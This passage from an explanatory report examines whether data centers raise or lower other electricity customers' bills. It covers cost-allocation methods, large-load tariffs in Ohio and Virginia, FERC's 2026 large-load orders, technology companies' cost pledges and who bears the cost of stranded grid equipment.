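Crosier and colleagues also show why investors might build too little. A new plant lowers the price that existing plants receive, so a company that owns many plants may earn more by keeping supply short. Their model exaggerates this problem because it has a single company owning all the supply. A competitor with no existing plants wouldn't have this reason to build less, though it could still worry that others would build too much.

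### Why the results differ

The studies cover different circumstances, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest. For most of the period Watten and colleagues examined, the country had plenty of capacity. National electricity demand fell slightly between 2014 and 2020, so many utilities could serve a data center with existing plants and lines. PJM still had more reserves than it needed in 2024, but by the July 2026 auction it could not buy enough capacity at the highest price it was allowed to pay.

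The Texas models forecast the effects of demand that hasn't arrived yet, and such forecasts can be wrong if companies cancel projects or developers build power plants faster than expected. But estimates based on the past can also mislead when conditions change, because a grid with enough capacity for data centers' early growth may not have enough for further growth. Data centers used about 4.5 percent of US electricity in 2024, and the Electric Power Research Institute expects them to use 9 to 17 percent by 2030.

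The studies also measure different prices. Watten and colleagues estimated the total price households paid, including the cost of local wires, while Crosier and colleagues modeled only wholesale prices. A fall in the average rate for all customers is even weaker evidence that other customers' bills fell, since data centers can pull the average down just by buying a lot of electricity at a low rate.

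Other customers' bills are most likely to fall where a regulated utility has spare plants and lines, the data center pays more than it costs to serve, and it stays long enough to pay for the equipment built for it. A data center can also help by using less power during the few hours when the grid is strained. Julien Dumoulin-Smith, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told a panel that charging data centers more of the grid's costs was "the closest thing to a silver bullet" for affordability. He added that the industry had not yet worked out how to do this adequately for transmission (Hale).

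Bills are most likely to rise where customers depend on market prices, reserves are low and developers can't add power supply quickly. New Jersey meets all three conditions. Charging data centers the full cost of their own connections would help, but New Jersey customers would still pay higher capacity prices because of data centers in Virginia.

Virginia is part of the same market, but its largest utility, Dominion, still owns power plants. When the capacity price rises, those plants earn more, which can offset much of what Dominion pays for its customers' capacity. This may be one reason Virginia added so many data centers without unusually large rate increases through 2024. The protection is only partial, because Dominion now plans to spend $25.9 billion on generation, and its customers will have to pay for whatever the data centers don't.

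## How costs are divided and who pays if demand falls short

Once a commission has set a utility's revenue requirement, it decides, usually in the same rate case, how much to collect from households, businesses and industrial customers. The guiding principle is cost causation, which means each class of customers should pay the costs of serving it. Most disputes arise because customers share so much of the equipment.

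### From total cost to a customer's rate

The utility first sorts its costs by function, such as generation, transmission, distribution and customer service. It then sorts the costs in each group by what drives them. Most of the cost of plants and lines depends on peak demand. Fuel costs depend on how much energy customers use, and the cost of meters and billing depends mainly on the number of customers.

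Next, the utility divides each type of cost among the customer classes. A data center that connects directly to a transmission line pays little or nothing for neighborhood wires. Finally, the commission turns each class's total into rates. Households mostly pay per kilowatt-hour, while large customers also pay a demand charge, a monthly price for each kilowatt of their highest load.

The most disputed choice is often how to measure peak demand. Suppose a utility must collect $400 million a year for transmission from a million homes and a group of data centers. The data centers draw a steady 1,000 megawatts. The homes draw 3,000 megawatts in the highest hour of the year, an average of 2,000 across the highest hours of the twelve months, and an average of 1,500 over the year.

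| How the utility divides the cost | Data centers' share | Data centers pay ($ million) | Households pay ($ million) | Monthly cost per home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest hour of the year | 25% | 100 | 300 | $25.00 |
| Average of 12 monthly peaks | 33% | 133 | 267 | $22.22 |
| Energy used over the year | 40% | 160 | 240 | $20.00 |

There are reasonable arguments for all three. The hour of highest demand largely determines how big the lines have to be, but the lines also bring in cheaper power all year, and data centers use them around the clock.

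A measure based on very few hours also lets flexible customers avoid much of the cost. If the data centers cut their load to 200 megawatts in the year's peak hour, their share under the first method falls from 25 percent to about 6 percent, and each home pays $31.25 a month. This is fair if the cut lets the utility build less, but if the utility has already built the lines, the cut mostly moves the cost to other customers. Texas divides most transmission costs by load at four summer peaks, and large users there have long shut down for a few hours to lower their bills.

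Using old data can also shift costs to households. If the data centers had drawn only 500 megawatts in the year the utility used for its calculation, their share under the monthly method would be 20 percent instead of 33 percent. Households would then pay an extra $53 million a year until the commission updated the figures, partly for lines the utility built to serve the data centers' growth.

### The estimate of $0.7 trillion for households

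PowerLines estimates that residential customers could have to pay for "over $0.7 trillion" of the planned $1.4 trillion. It multiplied electricity use by average prices and found that households accounted for $262.1 billion of the $552.8 billion Americans spent on electricity in 2025, or 47 percent. It then applied that share to the planned total. But 47 percent of $1.4 trillion is $0.66 trillion, which reaches $0.7 trillion only when rounded up. The same share of the $1,355 billion in the report's appendix is $643 billion.

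Households pay 47 percent of the $1,355 billion but use only 37 percent of the electricity, mainly because they need local wires that many large customers don't use. If the cost were divided by energy use instead, households would pay $506 billion.

Neither share fits new equipment well. The 47 percent comes from total revenue, which also pays for fuel, wages and assets built decades ago. Households might pay well over 47 percent of the cost of a suburban substation and well under that for a high-voltage line to a data center. PowerLines acknowledges that its shares cover public utilities and cooperatives, so they may not match those of investor-owned companies.

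The shares will change if data centers grow as utilities expect. If data centers add 600 billion kilowatt-hours of annual demand, about 15 percent of current US sales, and pay the average industrial price of 8.6 cents a kilowatt-hour, households' share of revenue would fall to 43 percent. That would lower their part of the $1,355 billion by about $55 billion. Households could still pay more in total than they do now because utilities would have much larger costs to recover.

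Another problem is that the total includes gas spending, perhaps about $190 billion. Many households would cover some of it through their gas bills, but electricity revenue is a poor guide to how much.

PowerLines' estimate also assumes that utilities carry out all their plans and that commissions let them recover the full cost. If both happen, about $500 billion to $650 billion seems a more reasonable range for households' share than "over $0.7 trillion", though heavy spending on local wires could push it higher. The range covers only the cost of the equipment, not the return to investors.

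### What a large-load tariff contains

Ordinary rates assume that new customers will replace those who leave, which is much less likely for a data center with its own substation than for a street of houses. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* that a data center can often arrive within 12 to 24 months, while new plants and transmission typically take three to seven years. A utility may therefore have to start building before it knows how much power the customer will use. A large-load tariff is meant to make the customer bear more of the risk that demand falls short.

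Its central feature is usually a minimum payment. Suppose a data center reserves 1,000 megawatts, and the utility builds equipment that costs $120 million a year. At a demand charge of $10 per kilowatt per month, the data center would cover the whole cost if it used all the capacity it reserved.

| | No minimum | 60% minimum | 85% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment if the site uses 600 megawatts ($ million) | 72 | 72 | 102 |
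| Cost left over ($ million) | 48 | 48 | 18 |
| Yearly payment if the site uses nothing ($ million) | 0 | 72 | 102 |
| Cost left over ($ million) | 120 | 48 | 18 |

A 60 percent minimum protects other customers if the data center never opens, but it has no effect if the site uses 600 megawatts. A 100 percent minimum would cover the full $120 million. Data center companies can object that they would then pay for spare capacity even if the utility found another customer for it. But a higher minimum would discourage them from reserving more than they need.

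Contract length determines how long the minimum lasts. Most tariffs also allow a ramp-up period, in which the reserved load rises in steps. If the reservation in the example grew by 250 megawatts a year, an 85 percent minimum would bring in $255 million over the first four years, while the utility's costs would be $480 million if it had built everything at the start.

Collateral is money or a guarantee that the utility can use if the customer stops paying. Suppose the customer posts two years of minimum payments, or $204 million, and goes bankrupt three years into a 14-year contract. It still owes $1,122 million, which is $918 million more than the collateral covers. The roughly $44 million per gigawatt that AEP has collected in Texas would cover about five months of minimum payments in this example. The comparison is rough because AEP's costs and contracts in Texas are different, but it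 shows why the financial strength of the customer or its parent company matters.

An exit fee lets a solvent customer end its contract early. If the data center left after eight years, it would have $612 million in minimum payments left. An exit fee of three years' payments would cover half of that, and the utility would need a new customer to make up the rest.

Many tariffs also put large customers in a separate class. This lets the commission see what they cost as a group and keeps that cost out of the rates ordinary factories pay. One data center can still subsidize another, because customers in the same class generally pay the same rates even if one needed a much longer line.

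### Ohio's tariff and the fall in requests

AEP's Ohio utility stopped signing new agreements with data centers in central Ohio in 2023 because it did not have enough transmission capacity. In July 2025, the state commission approved a tariff for new data centers larger than 25 megawatts. For up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period of up to four years, they must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve. They must also prove that they can afford it, and they must pay an exit fee if they cancel.

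After the tariff took effect, requests fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13 gigawatts. Many of the withdrawn requests were probably speculative or duplicates, since a developer with a real site and customer would have less reason to object to a minimum payment. But some developers may have moved genuine projects to other states or decided to generate their own power, and the totals don't show how much of the drop each of these explains.

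The tariff has not driven away every large developer, since SB Energy contracted for its 10.4-gigawatt Ohio site in 2026. It is too early to know how well the tariff protects other customers if a large project fails or uses much less power than it reserved. Because Ohio's utilities can't own regulated power plants, the minimum payments mainly protect customers from the cost of wires.

### Virginia's charges for grid connections

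The Virginia State Corporation Commission approved similar terms in November 2025 as part of a general review of Dominion's rates. Dominion had asked for $822 million more revenue in 2026 and a further $345 million in 2027, according to the commission's *Final Order* (2025). The commission created a class, GS-5, for customers that need at least 25 megawatts. WYDaily (2025) reported that, from January 2027, certain large customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for and 60 percent of the generation.

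The lower minimum for generation could matter a great deal because Dominion plans to spend so much on power plants. One argument for the lower minimum is that a surplus plant is easier to reuse than a substation beside an empty data center.

The new class is meant for customers that use power steadily. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers* reports that its members' average load must be at least 75 percent of their peak. Dominion's data center customers averaged 13 megawatts in 2013, and 300 megawatts is now typical. The older rate classes were not designed for single customers of that size.

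TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links* adds that new customers in the class face a 14-year service obligation. The 85 percent minimum also generally applies to existing large customers, except those that began service before 2016.

Minimum payments did not settle who should pay for particular transmission lines. In July 2026, Dominion was seeking about $1.5 billion through a transmission rider. Andrew Major, an attorney for the Virginia State Corporation Commission, argued that there was "glaring cross-class subsidization" in favor of new large customers whichever allocation method the commission chose (DiGangi, 2026, *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*).

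The commission's order of 31 July made two changes, one of them to the allocation method. Dominion had proposed to divide the cost according to the average of 12 monthly peaks, and the commission adjusted this to account for expected data center growth and the new 85 percent minimum. Utility Dive's *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers* (2026) reported that the typical household's increase fell from $2.90 a month to $0.94. Dominion did not have to give up any transmission projects.

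The other change requires data centers to pay up front toward the substations and lines that connect them to the main grid. It applies to new or expanding sites if Dominion would not otherwise need the equipment. The payment covers only the part of the cost that Dominion does not expect to recover through the site's transmission charges. If a connection costs $100 million and Dominion counts $70 million of expected charges toward it, the data center pays $30 million up front. If the expected charges exceed $100 million, it pays nothing up front.

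Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, overstated what the order does when she said data centers would pay "the full cost" of the transmission they require, a point TechInformed also makes. The up-front payment depends on a revenue forecast, which could be wrong. The data center's transmission charges are also supposed to help pay for the wider network, and money that Dominion counts toward a dedicated substation can't also pay for the network.

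The order leaves the largest costs for later. *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* (Aton, 2026) reports that the order does not cover the gas plants that Dominion wants to build or transmission projects farther from the data centers. The commission may consider the transmission projects when it reviews Dominion's new connection policy. It could charge individual data centers for them or spread the cost across the GS-5 class.

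Spreading the cost may be more practical for a regional line that serves 20 data centers, because no single data center made the line necessary. Deciding how much of the line benefits other customers would still be difficult.

Aton writes that the order should move hundreds of millions of dollars of costs away from the public. Spanberger's office gave a similar figure but did not publish a calculation. The amount will depend on how Dominion and the commission define which equipment qualifies. Dominion had until late October to propose the details. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision* that Microsoft had until November to appeal.

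### Federal rules for large loads

FERC's rules also affect retail customers, because federal transmission rates are part of the costs that states divide among them. In October 2025, the US energy secretary asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts. The proposal would have made customers with such loads pay for all the network upgrades they required.

On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or change their rules for large loads. The commissioners voted unanimously but declined to take over the connection process from the states, according to Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators connect large loads to transmission faster*. FERC's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthrough* (2026) lists preventing cost shifts among its aims, along with faster studies and new kinds of service for customers that can reduce their load.

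The law firm White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* describes the cost protection for sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect above 69 kilovolts. Whoever buys transmission service for the site, often its utility, would sign a cost recovery agreement with the grid operator and the owner of the lines. The agreement would guarantee a minimum contribution to the owner's revenue requirement, backed by collateral. If the data center never arrived, the buyer would owe the money instead of other transmission customers.

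If the buyer is a utility that serves households, the utility would owe the minimum contribution. Unless it had a matching contract with the data center, it could try to recover the money from its other retail customers. FERC lets the data center's collateral under a retail contract count toward the federal requirement, which should encourage utilities to sign such contracts. But it leaves states to prevent cost shifts between retail customers.

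The grid operators filed their proposals on 16 November. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counted five proposals with substantial changes. PJM proposed to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. PJM may have trouble getting the one-year review approved, because FERC's June orders said large-load studies should take no more than 60 to 90 days. Other operators focused on clearer cost information, flexible loads, and customers that bring their own generating capacity.

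The proposals were still open for comment in early December 2026, so federal protections for most of the country were not yet in force. The final rules could differ considerably between regions.

FERC had already rejected most of an earlier PJM plan in October. During supply shortages, PJM wanted to cut power first to large loads that had no matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). PJM's market monitor wants data centers to bring their own power, but the rejection makes it harder for a grid operator to insist on that.

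Utilities outside the regional grid operators' territories can propose their own rules. On 9 October, FERC approved measures from Duke's utility in the western Carolinas meant to protect its customers from the cost of connecting large loads. Objectors argued that costs could still shift to others. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns* that Commissioner David Rosner called the protections "meaningful, if imperfect". He also said that consumer protections were "inadequate across the country" and that FERC might need to do more.

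Some companies have signed individual agreements in the meantime. The owner of the transmission system in eastern Wisconsin told FERC that its agreements for a Microsoft data center campus would protect other customers, Utility Dive reported. The developer PowerHouse Hillwood complained that similar agreements at Exelon's utilities varied and reflected the utilities' monopoly power. Standard contracts would address that complaint and make it easier for regulators to spot weak protections.

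### What the technology companies have promised

The largest data center companies have pledged to cover the cost of their power, and their trade group, the Data Center Coalition, says the industry will pay the full cost of the energy it uses. These promises are imprecise. In the $400 million transmission example, the data centers could pay either $100 million or $160 million and claim to have paid their full share.

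The companies have also resisted some attempts to make payment compulsory. In Virginia, Amazon and Google wanted paying up front for connections to be optional for large customers, and Amazon argued that those who did so should get connected faster. A voluntary system would help companies in a hurry, but a company could decline to pay up front whenever ordinary rates were cheaper, which is when other customers most need protection.

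Meta has gone further in Louisiana, where Entergy is building three gas plants totaling about 2.26 gigawatts to serve Meta's data center. Xie and colleagues report that Meta's contract covers the revenue requirement of the plants and of up to 1.5 gigawatts of solar power. This is a much stronger commitment than a general pledge because it identifies the equipment and the utility can enforce it.

Duke has committed to the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which aims to keep data center costs off other customers' bills. North Carolina regulators brought up that commitment in September 2026 when they rejected Duke's request for a new gas turbine. They said Duke had not established how much of the facility was meant to serve data centers (DiGangi, 2026, *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over ‘staggering’ cost*). Without that information, nobody could tell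 whether data centers were paying their share. Rejecting a doubtful plant before construction protects customers better than arguing over an unused one afterward, although it could leave the state short of power if the demand arrives.

### Who pays for equipment that nobody needs

If a data center does not arrive and its collateral runs out, the commission has to divide the remaining cost between the utility's shareholders and its other customers. Under the "used and useful" test, customers pay only for equipment that serves them. This test is stricter than the prudence test, which a utility can pass even if nobody ends up needing the equipment.

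In 1967, for example, the Pennsylvania utility Duquesne Light and several other utilities planned to build seven nuclear plants together. After the oil crisis of the 1970s and the accident at Three Mile Island, demand was growing more slowly and nuclear power looked less attractive, so they canceled four of the plants in 1980. Duquesne had already spent about $35 million on its share.

The state commission found the spending prudent and let Duquesne recover it from customers over ten years. But a 1982 Pennsylvania law prohibited charges for plants that were not yet "used and useful", and the state's highest court ruled that the law applied. The US Supreme Court upheld the result in *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989), so shareholders bore the loss.

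The decision shows that a state can make shareholders pay even for prudent investments. It is less clear how far a state could go with a much larger loss. The Court considered whether Duquesne's rates as a whole were still reasonable, and recovering the money would have brought the company about $3.5 million a year, a tiny part of its revenue.

Many states have been more generous to utilities. A common compromise lets the company recover what it spent but not earn a return on it. Suppose customers repay the $1 billion cost of an abandoned line at $100 million a year for ten years. They pay the full cost of something they can't use. Investors also lose, because at the financing costs in the earlier example, those payments are worth only about $690 million when they begin.

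The test also works poorly for equipment that is only partly idle. If a data center reserves 1,000 megawatts and uses 600, its substation and lines are still in use, so a commission might leave their whole cost in the rate base. It could instead exclude the cost of the excess capacity, but it would first have to decide how much spare capacity is reasonable.

Utilities can argue that investors would require a higher return if shareholders bore this risk, which is probably true if the risk is large. But if allowed returns are already above the cost of equity, as Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate, customers already pay shareholders more than the current risk justifies.

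### What happens after the contracts expire

Even a data center that makes every payment may leave other customers with costs, because its contract is usually much shorter than the life of the equipment. After 14 years, the $1 billion line in the earlier example still has $650 million left to recover. Over the remaining 26 years, customers would pay about $1.4 billion, including returns and tax, which is half of the total they pay over the line's life.

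If the data center closed at that point, the line would cost about $83 million in the following year. The loss would be small if another customer took over the site or the line had become useful to the wider grid, but a line that served only the empty building would be worth very little.

Meta's contract with Entergy in Louisiana has an original term of 15 years, while gas plants commonly run for 30 years or more. Entergy would probably find another use for the plants if demand in the state kept growing, but its other customers would bear much of the risk that demand falls short.

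Commissions could require utilities to recover the whole cost during the contract. Depreciating the line over 14 years would raise its first-year charge by about 40 percent, from $115 million to about $161 million. The data center would pay more each year, and the utility would own a fully paid line when the contract ended. A data center company that stayed for 30 years could reasonably object, since other customers would then benefit from a line it had already paid for. A credit for customers that renew their contracts would deal with that objection.

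When a data center's contract ends, its owner will be in a stronger position to negotiate, although the site is unlikely to close after the owner has spent billions of dollars on it. If the owner threatens to leave or to generate its own power, the utility may offer a discount, because any payment above the cost of continuing to serve the site is better than none. The commission would then have to decide whether shareholders or other customers should make up the difference.
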